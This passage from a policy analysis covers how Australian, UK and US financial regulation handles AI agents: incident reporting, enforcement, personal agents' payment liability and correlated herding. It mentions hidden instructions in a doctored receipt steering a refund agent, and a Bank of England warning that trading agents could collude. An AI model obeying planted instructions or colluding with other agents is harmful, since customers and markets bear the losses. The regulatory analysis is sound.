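| Rule | Deadline | Trigger | Would the silent fault qualify? |
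|---|---|---|---|
| CPS 230, incidents | 72 hours after the bank becomes aware | Likely material effect on finances or on the ability to maintain critical operations | Probably not at a large bank |
| CPS 230, disruption | 24 hours | Disruption to a critical operation beyond a tolerance level | No, because the service keeps running |
| CPS 234, incidents | 72 hours after the bank becomes aware | Security incident that materially affected the bank or its customers, or could have, or that the bank reported to another regulator | Only if it counts as a security incident |
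| CPS 234, weaknesses | 10 business days after the bank becomes aware | Material weakness in a security control that the bank does not expect to fix promptly | Only if a security control is at fault |
| UK rules from March 2027 | As soon as practicable, with 24 hours expected | Possible threat to the bank's safety, or intolerable harm to consumers | Probably not |
| US 36-hour rule | 36 hours after the bank determines that a qualifying incident has occurred | Material disruption or degradation of services or a major business line | Probably not |

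The fault costs the bank up to $432,000 in thirty days, which a large bank could reasonably call immaterial. At the insurer that decides $12,000 claims, the same fault would cost $43.2 million, which the insurer would almost certainly have to report.

CPS 234 has a wider notification trigger than CPS 230 because it includes potential effects and harm to customers' interests, financial or not. The fault might well meet that test if it turned away 3,600 honest customers, but a misread policy is hard to classify as a security incident. The bank might therefore have to report the refusals to APRA within 72 hours if hidden instructions caused them, but not if a model update did.

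The PRA comes closest to describing a silent fault. In one of its examples, an analyst uploads an incorrect payment file, a check fails to flag the mismatches, and the firm misallocates many customers' money. The PRA treats this as a single incident, and it also groups events that share a root cause. Under that approach, 3,600 wrong decisions from one update would count as one large incident.

The PRA also rejected requests from seven respondents to limit reporting to important business services, so a bank could not avoid reporting by leaving refunds off that list. Several firms wanted more prescriptive thresholds, like those in the EU's rules on digital resilience, but the PRA kept a judgement-based test because the same incident can affect firms very differently. This test is reasonable for outages, but it lets a large bank decide that no plausible error by its refund agent could threaten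 the bank's safety.

### Deadlines that start too late

Most of these deadlines start only when the bank becomes aware of an incident or decides that it is serious. A bank that checks 50 decisions a quarter would take about 234 days on average to notice the silent fault, so a 72-hour deadline adds only about 1% to the delay. Cutting the deadline to 24 hours would save at most two days, but requiring daily samples would bring the discovery forward by more than seven months.

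Regulators will also miss useful warnings. The UK rules exclude near misses, and CPS 230 requires firms to record them but not, in general, to report them. If a clerk spots hidden wording in a doctored receipt just before the AI agent pays the refund, the bank may not have to report it. But if ten banks caught the same wording in one week, that would be good evidence of a coordinated attack.

APRA could close part of this gap without a new act by amending CPS 230. For example, it could require a bank to report errors with a single cause once they affect more than 1,000 customers, whatever they cost the bank. The silent fault would pass that threshold in just over eight days, although the bank would still have to detect it. APRA would also receive more reports about minor problems.

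### What regulators can do about a failure

CPS 230 lets APRA impose reviews, extra capital and licence conditions on a bank. APRA can also accept a court-enforceable undertaking, a promise that a court can compel the bank to keep, or ask a court to impose a penalty where legislation provides for one.

APRA used several of these tools on Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks. APRA says it added $500 million to the bank's capital requirement in July 2019 and another $500 million that December. Westpac later gave an enforceable undertaking and appointed an independent reviewer to check its progress. APRA removed half the extra capital requirement in July 2024 and the rest only after it was satisfied that the work was complete.

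Two cases from 2026 suggest that APRA is still willing to use its powers. *APRA seeks $8m Bendigo cyber control penalty* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reported in August that APRA was seeking an $8 million penalty from Bendigo, Australia's sixth-largest bank, over its cyber controls. *APRA slaps ING with capital add-on over liquidity failures* (Martin, 2026) reported that APRA had imposed licence conditions and an extra $50 million capital requirement on ING's Australian bank after finding that it had overstated its liquidity for years.

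UK regulators can require a firm to pay for a review by an outside expert, restrict what the firm may do and impose fines without a statutory maximum. US banking agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, impose civil penalties and, in extreme cases, end its deposit insurance.

For the refund agent, a direction would probably do more good than a fine. A regulator could tell the bank to have clerks approve every payment until the error rate fell below 2%, and to repay customers it had wrongly refused. The time needed to find those customers would depend on the bank's records. Reviewing every decision from a thirty-day fault at ten minutes each would take 20,000 hours. If the bank could identify the type of merchant evidence the agent had misread, and that type appeared in 200 disputes a day, it would need to review only those disputes, which would take 1,000 hours.

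### How APRA responded to the Medibank attack

APRA can act on a failure without a rule written for the technology involved, as it did with Medibank, a large Australian health insurer. In October 2022, criminals stole personal data belonging to about 9.7 million current and former Medibank customers. After examining the incident, APRA (2023) announced in June 2023 that it would raise Medibank's capital requirement by $250 million from 1 July. It said the increase reflected weaknesses in Medibank's "information security environment" but did not name CPS 234.

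Unlike a fine, the $250 million stayed with Medibank, which had to hold it against possible losses until it had completed an agreed programme of repairs to APRA's satisfaction. APRA said it wanted to speed up that work. It also planned a technology review focused on governance and risk culture, and expected Medibank to consider cutting executives' pay.

Medibank said it already had enough capital to meet the charge and would still have $148 million unallocated. A Citigroup analyst agreed that the insurer could deal with the charge "relatively easily", but told Insurance Journal (2023) that it would stop Medibank from returning capital to shareholders in the near term, apart from its ordinary dividend. If shareholders could have earned six percentage points more on that capital elsewhere, the charge would have cost them about $15 million a year.

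Shareholders also relied on CPS 234 in a class action alleging that Medibank had breached it (Clyde & Co, *A new fight?*, 2023). The law firm believed this was the first shareholder class action based on an alleged breach of a prudential standard. A bank that neglected the refund agent's security could face a similar claim if a serious attack became public and its share price fell.

APRA could respond in the same way to a large prompt injection attack, because the duty to protect information assets does not depend on how the attacker got in. But APRA took eight months to announce the charge against Medibank, even though the attack was public. The case is therefore good evidence that APRA can enforce a technology-neutral standard after a public disaster, but much weaker evidence that it would discover an agent making bad decisions that nobody had noticed.

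### The status of APRA's letter on AI

APRA tried to act earlier with its April letter on AI. It based the letter on its late-2025 review of large firms but addressed it to every firm it regulates. APRA said it would take stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, pursue enforcement against any firm that failed to manage AI risks in proportion to its size and complexity.

APRA said in the media release published with the letter that it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". Clayton Utz thinks the letter goes materially beyond the existing standards, and points out that it gives supervisors specific expectations to test a firm against. Rockman, McQuillen and colleagues (2026), in *APRA sharpens expectations on AI governance and risk management*, likewise expect a shift from principle-based guidance to active supervision of AI risk.

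As APRA says, the letter creates no new legal duty, but the law firms are right that it changes what firms have to do in practice. Before the letter, a bank could have argued that checking 50 refund decisions a quarter was enough to comply with CPS 230. In the letter, APRA says it expects continuous monitoring in proportion to how critical the use is. APRA would still have to show that the bank had breached CPS 230, because the letter is not legally binding, but the bank could no longer plausibly claim that it didn't know what APRA expected.

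This gives APRA a quick way to raise standards as agents change. But firms may treat the letter as binding even though it never went through the formal process for making a standard. Clayton Utz advises firms to approach APRA early because doing so leads to "a materially softer supervisory posture" than waiting for an examination, but firms with less legal advice might not know that.

*Corporate Plan 2026-27* (2026), published in August, suggests that supervision will remain APRA's main tool. APRA tells firms to expect more frequent and deeper engagement on AI and cyber risks, and to be ready to show how they manage those risks. It will also keep reviewing how firms have implemented CPS 230, concentrating on general insurers and specialist payment providers.

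The plan's list of changes to prudential standards does not include a standard on AI. APRA also wants the year's policy changes to leave the overall burden on industry broadly unchanged, so a demanding new AI standard might require it to ease other requirements. APRA says its priorities could change as risks emerge, and in the April letter it left open further policy action.

### What US examiners may criticise

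US regulators have moved in the other direction. On 27 August 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a final rule limiting what their examiners can treat as a serious problem. They had proposed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 2 November 2026.

The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the main legal grounds for enforcement against a bank. The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if it continues, be likely to cause such harm or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Some courts had relied on a broader 1966 description, which covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss.

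Examiners more often use a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank must address. They can now issue one only if the bank has actually violated a banking or related law, or if an imprudent practice has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to cause such harm or a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. For lesser weaknesses, they can make a "supervisory observation", but the bank decides whether to act on it.

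If the silent fault continued all year, it would cost the bank about $5.3 million. That would not materially harm a bank with annual profits of $1 billion, so under the rule an examiner who found poor testing might be able to offer only an observation. If the agent instead wrongly refused refunds and the bank broke the federal rules on disputed card payments, examiners could issue a formal finding based on the violation, even if the financial effect was small.

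According to the rule in the Federal Register (2026), opponents argued that waiting until serious harm was likely would often be too late. They also warned that the agencies were neglecting operational risks, harm to consumers, and rare but severe events. The agencies replied that examiners should concentrate on the financial risks most likely to cause bank failures, and cited the 2023 collapses of Silicon Valley Bank and other banks. Supporters complained that examiners had spent too much time on policies and paperwork.

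The agencies have a reasonable case for setting priorities, but the financial test fits AI agents poorly. The agencies acknowledged a similar problem with individuals, whose misconduct at a large bank would rarely have met the proposed definition because one person can seldom damage the whole bank's finances. They therefore excluded individuals from the final definition. A single AI agent at a large bank presents much the same problem, but the financial test still applies to the bank.

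The agencies did include some flexibility. The threshold for material harm falls as the risks from a bank's size, complexity and activities rise. Examiners can also consider several practices together, so weak testing of fifty agents might meet the threshold even if weak testing of one would not.

The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). This narrower approach limits the effect of the OCC's November framework for examining AI. An examiner can use the framework to question a bank about the refund agent's errors and authority, but may have no power to require better testing.

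### No known penalty over an AI agent

By early December 2026, no financial regulator appears to have publicly penalised a firm over the actions of an AI agent. The nearest cases involve simpler automation. In 2012, faulty trading software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $12 million the following year. In 2025, the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that its AI underwriting model put Black and Hispanic applicants at risk of unfair treatment.

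Both cases relied on rules that did not mention AI agents. Like an agent, Knight's software acted on its own, so a firm would struggle to argue that an automated system's independence excused the firm's lack of controls. But Knight's losses were enormous and immediate, and a bank cannot learn from either case how much testing an agent needs.

The absence of penalties is weak evidence that existing powers do not work. Few firms give agents much freedom, and enforcement is slow. TSB's fine came more than four years after its failed computer migration. If a bank's agent had caused serious harm in early 2026, the public might not hear of a penalty until 2030.

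### Whether supervisors can assess an agent

APRA criticised firms' risk and audit teams for lacking the skills to assess agents, and its own supervisors need similar skills. For 2026–27, APRA has a budget of $278 million, 1% less than the year before, and expects its headcount to fall from 907 to 900. It is investing in training, building data tools for supervisors and choosing its first priority uses of AI. It hopes AI will help it identify risks earlier and understand how financial firms use the technology. These plans are sensible, but most were still at an early stage in August.

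Supervisors also have to keep up with systems that change faster than the usual review cycle. One person would need more than four weeks to recheck 1,000 of the refund agent's dispute decisions at ten minutes each. APRA could do that for a few important agents, but not for every new version at every firm, so it will usually have to judge whether a bank's own tests are good enough.

Comparable data would make that easier. APRA can already collect data from the firms it regulates, and it plans to formalise its collection of data on material service providers. It could also require large firms to report quarterly on every agent used in a critical operation, including its error rate, how many of its decisions were checked and any change of model. A bank that had checked only 50 of the refund agent's 360,000 decisions in a quarter would then stand out, even if it had found no errors.

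## Risks outside and between regulated firms

A bank could follow every prudential standard without preventing two problems with AI agents. First, technology companies plan to offer personal agents that manage customers' money, and those companies may have no financial licence. Even complete data from every bank would leave out these agents. Second, thousands of agents built on one model could make the same decision at the same moment, and data on each bank's own agents would not show the combined effect.

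### When a personal agent needs permission

UK financial regulation applies to activities, not to kinds of company. As Mills explains, a business needs FCA authorisation if it carries out a specified activity for a specified product "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. The Treasury specifies the activities and products. The regulatory perimeter is the line between activities that need authorisation and those that do not.

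Suppose a technology company launches an assistant that explains how savings accounts work. The company does not usually need permission to give general information like this. It generally doesn't need permission to recommend a particular cash savings account either, because the rules on investment advice do not cover deposits. But if the assistant recommends a particular investment fund to a particular person, the company is probably giving regulated advice. Introducing the customer to a lender is probably credit broking, and making payments from the customer's bank account is a payment service. The company could cross the regulatory perimeter through a series of software updates without deciding to become a financial firm.

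The FCA addressed such products in its statement of 24 November 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists the activities that may need authorisation: payment services, financial promotions, authorised information services, credit broking or intermediation, and financial advice. The FCA warned that a company cannot escape these requirements by describing itself as a technology provider.

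Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, puts the licensing line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting. That is a useful rule of thumb but incomplete, because a company can need permission to give advice even if its agent never handles the customer's money.

The FCA expects some products to need authorisation at launch and others to need it later. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) points out that a company has to reassess whether it needs authorisation as it adds functions. The FCA also said it would intervene where necessary against companies that offer regulated services without permission, which is a criminal offence. But the statement does not change the regulatory perimeter, and the FCA acknowledged that Parliament sets it.

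### Influence without a regulated activity

Mills considers the activity-based test broadly sound because it applies whatever technology a firm uses, but he thinks it works less well when an AI system shapes a customer's decision without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. About 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few realise they would have no formal route to compensation if the advice were bad.

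The test can also put regulated firms at a disadvantage. Under rules on "targeted support", an authorised firm can make recommendations designed for groups of customers with similar characteristics. A general-purpose tool can tailor its answer to one person's salary, debts and pension, possibly without the same obligations. Mills adds that subscriptions, referral fees and paid placement could make the boundary even less clear. An assistant might compare ten loans and rank first the one whose lender pays the most for placement, while the customer assumes that it is the cheapest.

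There is a good argument for moving carefully. Only about 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, so strict rules could take away the only personal help that many people have. Mills also saw no technology firm trying to make financial services a core business. He recommended that the FCA review the use of general-purpose tools within three to six months of his July report, then decide whether to amend its guidance, ask the government to change the regulatory perimeter or make no change.

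In the meantime, the FCA expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and advice. A disclaimer may make some customers more cautious, but it does not compensate those who lose money.

### One mistaken payment

Suppose a customer tells a personal agent to pay household bills of up to £500 each from a UK bank account. A plumber sends a reminder about a £480 bill that the customer has already paid, and the agent pays it again.

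The bank's duty to refund the money depends first on whether the customer consented to the payment. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a customer authorises a payment by consenting to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with the bank. If the bank had accepted a standing permission for bills of up to £500, the second £480 payment was probably authorised, even though the customer never wanted to pay twice.

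The bank must also normally authenticate the customer using at least two of something they know, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For most online payments, the check must also be specific to the amount and the payee. An agent has no fingerprint, so the customer must either approve each payment or rely on an exception, such as the one for payees on a trusted list. Mills finds that existing payment frameworks assume human approval and do not fit agents that act alone. Even a perfect check would not have caught this mistake, because authentication only establishes who gave an instruction.

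A bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but the customer has no such right for an authorised payment and so initially bears the £480 loss. The plumber would probably have to return the money, because English law generally lets people recover what they paid by mistake. If the plumber had gone out of business, the customer would have to seek the money from the technology company, whose terms might limit its liability. Mills notes that consumer protection law may help in some cases, but cites the Law Commission's finding that the law's effectiveness can depend on context. If the company were an authorised firm, the customer could also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

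Small changes to the example produce different answers.

| What the agent does | Probable legal position | Who bears the loss at first |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the £480 bill twice, within its limit | Authorised | Customer |
| Pays £900, although the customer gave the bank a £500 limit | Unauthorised | Bank |
| Pays £900, although the customer set a £500 limit in the agent's app | Open to dispute, especially if the customer shared a password | Uncertain |
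| Enters the wrong account number | The bank followed the instruction correctly but must try to recover the money | Customer |
| Pays a fraudster's fake invoice | Banks must reimburse many scam victims up to £85,000, but the rules concern deceived consumers, not deceived software | Uncertain |

The customer can therefore bear the loss if an agent stays within its limit, while the bank can bear it if the agent exceeds the limit. If the agent pays through a licensed payment initiation provider (a company that starts payments from accounts at other firms), the bank must still refund an unauthorised payment first. The bank can then recover the money from the provider if the provider was at fault.

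### Why banks are blocking these agents

Journalists reported in November that five large UK lenders were blocking customers' agents. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for risks to the whole financial system, considered such restrictions the same month. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the FPC identified unresolved questions about accountability, liability and compensation.

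The banks have a sensible reason for caution. If a bank cannot see the limits a customer has set for an agent, it may have to refund a payment it could not have recognised as wrong. It may also be unable to tell an agent using the customer's password from a thief using it. The FCA asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on.

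Banks also have a commercial reason to block agents. According to Mills, UK consumers keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts, and an agent that looked for better rates would move some of it. But by law, banks must give licensed payment initiation providers access to customers' accounts unless the bank has justified concerns about unauthorised or fraudulent access. A technology company that obtained a licence would therefore be much harder to block than one that logged in with the customer's password.

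Customers might respond to a block by having an agent operate the bank's website as a person would. That would be worse for everyone, because the bank would have no record of what the customer had permitted.

It would be better for the bank to hold the permission itself. Mills recommends permissions that customers grant in advance, limit and can withdraw, with a verifiable link between the agent and the customer. The bank could then refuse a £900 payment under a £500 limit, and could query a second payment for the same invoice. In October, PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA planned a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The FCA has also told consumers that they can approve each transaction or let an agent work within set limits. O’Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for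 agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA said on 30 November that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

Limits alone would not settle who pays for mistakes within them. The Treasury set the refund rules in regulations, so the FCA cannot change them through guidance. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) noted that the Treasury intended to consult on how payments regulation should adapt to AI agents. Making the agent's provider repay errors such as the second £480 would put the cost on the company best able to prevent them. But providers might then pass the cost on to customers or refuse to offer agents that pay bills.

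### When many agents make the same choice

An agent that moves savings to a better account could benefit its owner but cause trouble if enough other agents did the same. Mills suggests that money could move continuously as agents optimise for individual customers. According to Business Quarter, the FPC is concerned that faster movements of deposits would give banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended.

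Suppose 100,000 customers of one bank each keep £20,000 in an account that an agent manages, for a total of £2 billion. On any given day, each agent has a 5% chance of moving the money elsewhere. If the agents decide independently, about 5,000 customers leave and the bank loses about £100 million in deposits, with a standard deviation of only £1.4 million, which it can plan for. If every agent uses the same model and reaches the same conclusion, the average daily outflow is still £100 million, but nobody leaves on nineteen days out of twenty, and on the other day the bank loses the whole £2 billion.

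Most real cases would fall between these extremes. If p is the chance that each agent moves the money, n the number of agents and ρ the correlation between any two agents' decisions, the standard deviation of the share that leaves is √(p(1 − p)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)). As n grows, the last term approaches zero but ρ remains. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation in the example is £44 million, about thirty times as high as with independent agents. Adding another million customers would barely reduce the standard deviation of the share that leaves.

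People can already move money quickly. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. International liquidity rules generally assume that a bank under stress loses 5% of its most stable retail deposits over thirty days, and 10% or more of other retail deposits. If AI agents controlled 20% of a bank's retail deposits and moved half of that money out in an afternoon, the bank would lose 10% of its retail deposits that day. Insured depositors have little reason to flee a failing bank, but their agents could still move their money to earn a higher rate.

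Shared models could also affect who gets credit. Suppose ten lenders each refuse 40% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, all ten would refuse only about one applicant in 10,000. If they all used the same model in the same way, all ten would refuse the same 40%. Each lender would approve 60% of applicants in both cases, so validating each lender's system separately would not reveal the difference. Real lenders fall somewhere in between, since many already use the same credit records.

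### Evidence from markets and simulations

The clearest warning comes from older trading software. On 6 May 2010, according to the US regulators' report on the "flash crash", a trader used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began rapidly trading contracts with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The rising volume made the original program sell faster. An automatic five-second pause at the exchange broke the cycle, and prices began to recover.

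None of these programs used a foundation model, and they did not all follow the same strategy. The episode shows that fast automated systems can amplify one another's behaviour, but it is weak evidence about how often agents built on one model would act alike.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee report a more reassuring result from an experiment that put language models in the position of traders in a classic study of herding. Each model received a private clue about an asset's value, saw what earlier traders had done and decided whether to trade. Compared with human traders, the models relied more on their own clues and were less inclined to follow the crowd. However, they could be induced to herd when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit and following others was the best way to do so.

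That experiment tested whether agents copy one another, but agents with the same model and the same news might all sell without knowing what the others had done. Agents in a real market would often have the same news, whereas the experiment gave each trader a separate clue.

The Bank of England is studying the problem more directly through Project Logos, which simulates a market in which AI agents act as portfolio managers. Its partners are the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. Breeden said the project aims to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. It could also explore whether including public policy objectives in agents' goals would help. The Bank does not appear to have published results by early December.

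In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) calculate the expected harm from one agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and the number of cases exposed, which they call the "blast radius". For the refund agent, a 1% error rate, $120 per mistake and 4,000 cases give an expected loss of $4,800 a day. For many agents built on one foundation model, they prove that part of the worst-case loss remains however many agents there are, much as ρ remains in the deposit example. Separating the agents from one another limits contagion but does not protect against a fault they all share from the start.

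Nagaraj and Lee conclude from this that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before problems occur. They also argue that firms will spend too little on prevention, because much of the benefit goes to others. But their claim that detection fails concerns irreversible harm and assumes that nobody can intercept the harmful action in time. A bank can delay a large transfer and a lender can reconsider a refusal, so monitoring should still be useful for many financial decisions. Their model uses illustrative numbers, and they leave open how to calibrate it to real data. It therefore gives regulators a reason to measure shared dependence, but no basis yet for choosing a limit.

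### From no systemic risk to a planned stress test

Official concern has grown over the past year. In October 2025, FPC member Jonathan Hall told MPs that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026, the FPC judged that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would pose systemic risk. Breeden told MPs that the FPC expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and had asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

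In November the FPC still considered agents' role in systemically important functions limited, but it wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. That month's Bank of England *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. Earlier in November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, meaning traders' willingness to keep buying and selling (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

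This caution seems about right. Hardly any UK firms give agents broad autonomy yet, so agents are unlikely to cause a market-wide failure today. But regulators would have little time to design safeguards if firms quickly gave agents more autonomy.

Stress tests are one way to prepare. The AI-driven disruption that APRA will model in 2027, according to Recamara, could mean events as different as an outage at a supplier, a cyber attack or a crash in AI companies' shares. Testing for any of these would not show how agents at different banks respond to one another. The Bank of England is planning its own 2027 test of cyber incidents and is analysing how AI investment and adoption could affect the wider economy.

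A conventional stress test applies the same adverse scenario to each bank and calculates its losses separately. It can miss herding, because agents that each pass the test alone might still all try to sell the same bond. To study herding, regulators need at least two rounds, so that each firm can react to what the others did in the first. The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario did this with about 50 firms, but it relied on people to say how they would respond. With agents, regulators could ask firms to run copies of their actual systems in a simulated market.

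### Who could act on the whole system

Existing powers cover more of this risk than firm-by-firm standards do. The FPC can recommend action to the FCA and the PRA, which must comply or explain why not, and it can recommend that the Treasury change the regulatory perimeter. The PRA could require banks to hold more liquid assets if agents made deposits less stable. UK rules already require algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel all their orders at once, and trading venues to be able to halt trading.

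Breeden has raised the possibility of stronger guardrails that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Halts work best on exchanges. According to a conference contribution published by the ECB (2026), halts may be less effective in private or fragmented markets, where agents may increasingly trade. A halt also traps people who need to sell for unrelated reasons.

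The table sets out who could probably make the main changes in the UK.

| Change | Who could make it |
|---|---|
| Clarify when a conversation with an AI system becomes regulated advice | FCA, through guidance |
| Adapt authentication to payments by agents | FCA, by amending its technical standards |
| Make banks hold more liquid assets against faster withdrawals | PRA |
| Make agents' providers refund mistaken but authorised payments | Treasury, through new regulations |
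| Bring a new activity within the perimeter | Treasury, through an order that Parliament approves |
| Extend direct oversight of critical suppliers to harms that do not threaten the whole system | Parliament, through an act |
| Give the FCA direct enforcement powers under digital markets and consumer law | Parliament, through an act |

The Treasury can also bring an activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation. Under the Designated Activities Regime, it can designate an activity through regulations, without a new act, and let the FCA write rules for anyone who carries it out. For example, it might designate the ranking of financial products by an AI assistant, and the FCA could then require the assistant to disclose referral fees.

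Mills recommends that, in the longer term, the FCA consider asking for stronger powers over designated activities and critical suppliers, and for direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. Leaving these changes until later makes sense because the FCA does not yet know how much harm personal agents cause, and the Competition and Markets Authority can already act under that law. The case for a new act would be much stronger if a widely used assistant harmed many customers without carrying out any activity that the Treasury could readily define.

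Australia has a similar division of powers. APRA could change its liquidity standard for banks, and it can make rules for non-bank lenders whose lending contributes materially to financial instability. But APRA has no general authority over a technology company's personal agent. ASIC licenses financial advice and dealing under categories that parliament and the government set.

In the US, a council of regulators can place a non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress could threaten financial stability. This power covers only companies that earn at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities or have at least 85% of their assets in them. A large technology company could manage millions of customers' savings through a personal agent and still fall far below both thresholds, so Congress would have to change the law before the council could place it under supervision.

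## Technology-neutral rules compared with AI-specific rules

Regulators could respond to many of these problems with AI-specific rules. Australia and the UK have mostly chosen not to, while Singapore and the EU have gone further. The debate over which approach works better often confuses a rule's scope (any technology or one kind of system) with its precision (a broad duty or a precise one).

| | Broad duty | Precise duty |
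|---|---|---|
| Any technology | CPS 230's duty to manage operational risk | The EU's thresholds for reporting technology incidents |
| One kind of system | Singapore's guidelines on AI | EU and UK rules on trading algorithms |

The main Australian and UK duties that apply to AI agents are technology-neutral and broad. Some complaints about them are about this neutrality, but others are about vagueness, which a regulator could fix without mentioning AI.

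### Why regulators prefer neutral rules

Technology-neutral rules go out of date more slowly than AI-specific ones. APRA wrote CPS 234 in 2018, and it covers the refund agent. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, so legislators had to add one during the negotiations. Concern about rules going out of date may also explain why US regulators left agents out of their model risk guidance.

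In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops pointed out that lawmakers who call for neutrality may want to regulate effects instead of methods, hold online and offline conduct to the same standard, avoid favouring one technology, or make the law last. Equal treatment matters most to the refund agent's customers, because the bank owes them the same duties whether a clerk or the agent decides. Koops also noted that a more abstract law may last longer but leaves people less certain what it requires.

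Technology-neutral rules also leave the choice of controls to people who know the system. Suppose a regulator required a clerk to approve every refund an AI agent proposes. Clerks overrule some correct decisions, so that rule could make the service slightly worse on a normal day. Under a neutral rule, a bank could discover this by testing and have its clerks check a sample of refunds instead.

Firms like this freedom. According to the Bank of England, most firms at its roundtables in late 2025 saw no need yet for detailed AI rules and thought its principles left enough room to innovate within clear limits. ASIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms in Asia, told Singapore's regulator that a technology-neutral, principles-based framework was essential. But the Bank held its roundtables to learn what was holding back the adoption of AI, so they are good evidence that the rules do not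 obstruct firms but much weaker evidence that the rules keep customers safe.

### The assumptions behind neutral wording

A rule that names no technology can still suit only one. The legal scholar Chris Reed distinguished several meanings of neutrality in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007). Electronic signatures show why the distinctions matter. The EU's 1999 directive on electronic signatures named no method, but its conditions for the most trusted kind of signature fitted public-key cryptography much better than any other method. UK payment rules have a similar problem with AI agents, because their authentication checks are designed for human customers.

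Prudential rules also rest on unstated assumptions. Much checking assumes that either a person made the decision and can explain it, or a program made it and will give the same answer again. The refund agent fits neither description well, because its account of its reasons may be wrong and it may decide the same dispute differently next time. If it would approve a borderline claim 80% of the time, two runs will disagree in 32% of such cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A bank that responds to a complaint by running the claim once more will therefore learn little about whether the original decision was sound.

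Rules on managing change are written for software that changes when somebody releases a new version. A supplier's updates resemble releases, even if the bank never learns of them. But the refund agent's shared notes grow with every case, so the system changes slightly between the first dispute of the day and the last. Nobody can retest it after each note. The bank could collect new notes for a month and test the agent with them before letting it use them, though no rule specifically requires this.

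Operational resilience rules mostly rest on the assumption that a failure will be obvious, as an outage is. But a fault in an AI agent can go unnoticed while the agent pays the wrong people.

AI-specific rules can rest on bad assumptions too. A law that required human approval would assume that people catch an agent's mistakes, and experiments give good reason to doubt that. Regulators can usually correct a bad assumption in guidance faster than legislators can in a statute, which favours keeping the detail out of primary law under either approach.

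### How vague duties affect firms

Broad duties can make firms too careful. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), Julia Black described a "compliance paradox" in which principles give firms freedom in how they comply, yet can lead them to behave conservatively or all in the same way. A firm that tries something unusual risks learning later that its regulator disagrees.

The roundtables offer some support for this. Participants said that firms' risk teams were cautious about AI, which could delay its introduction, but disagreed about whether the teams were too cautious. One possible reason for the caution was a wish to show supervisors comprehensive evidence of compliance. Another was a shortage of AI skills, which clearer rules would not fix.

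The same vagueness lets other firms do too little, such as checking only 50 refund decisions a quarter.

The UK has seen a principles-based approach lose credibility before. The Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, promoted "more principles-based regulation" in 2007, just before the financial crisis. In March 2009 its chief executive, Hector Sants, said the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". However, the authority's own review had found serious failings in its supervision of Northern Rock, a bank that needed rescuing in 2007. It is difficult to blame the rules alone, because broad rules depend heavily on supervisors who ask hard questions.

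Black also observed that general principles can acquire very specific meanings as regulators interpret them. APRA's April letter on AI is an example of this middle course. Some firms at the Bank's roundtables similarly wanted supervisors to share examples of good and bad practice, or experts to agree on them.

### The Treasury Committee and "wait and see"

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were taking a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need. It also called for AI-specific stress tests and asked for critical suppliers to be designated. None of these steps required an AI law, and the committee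 mainly objected to how slowly the regulators were using their existing powers.

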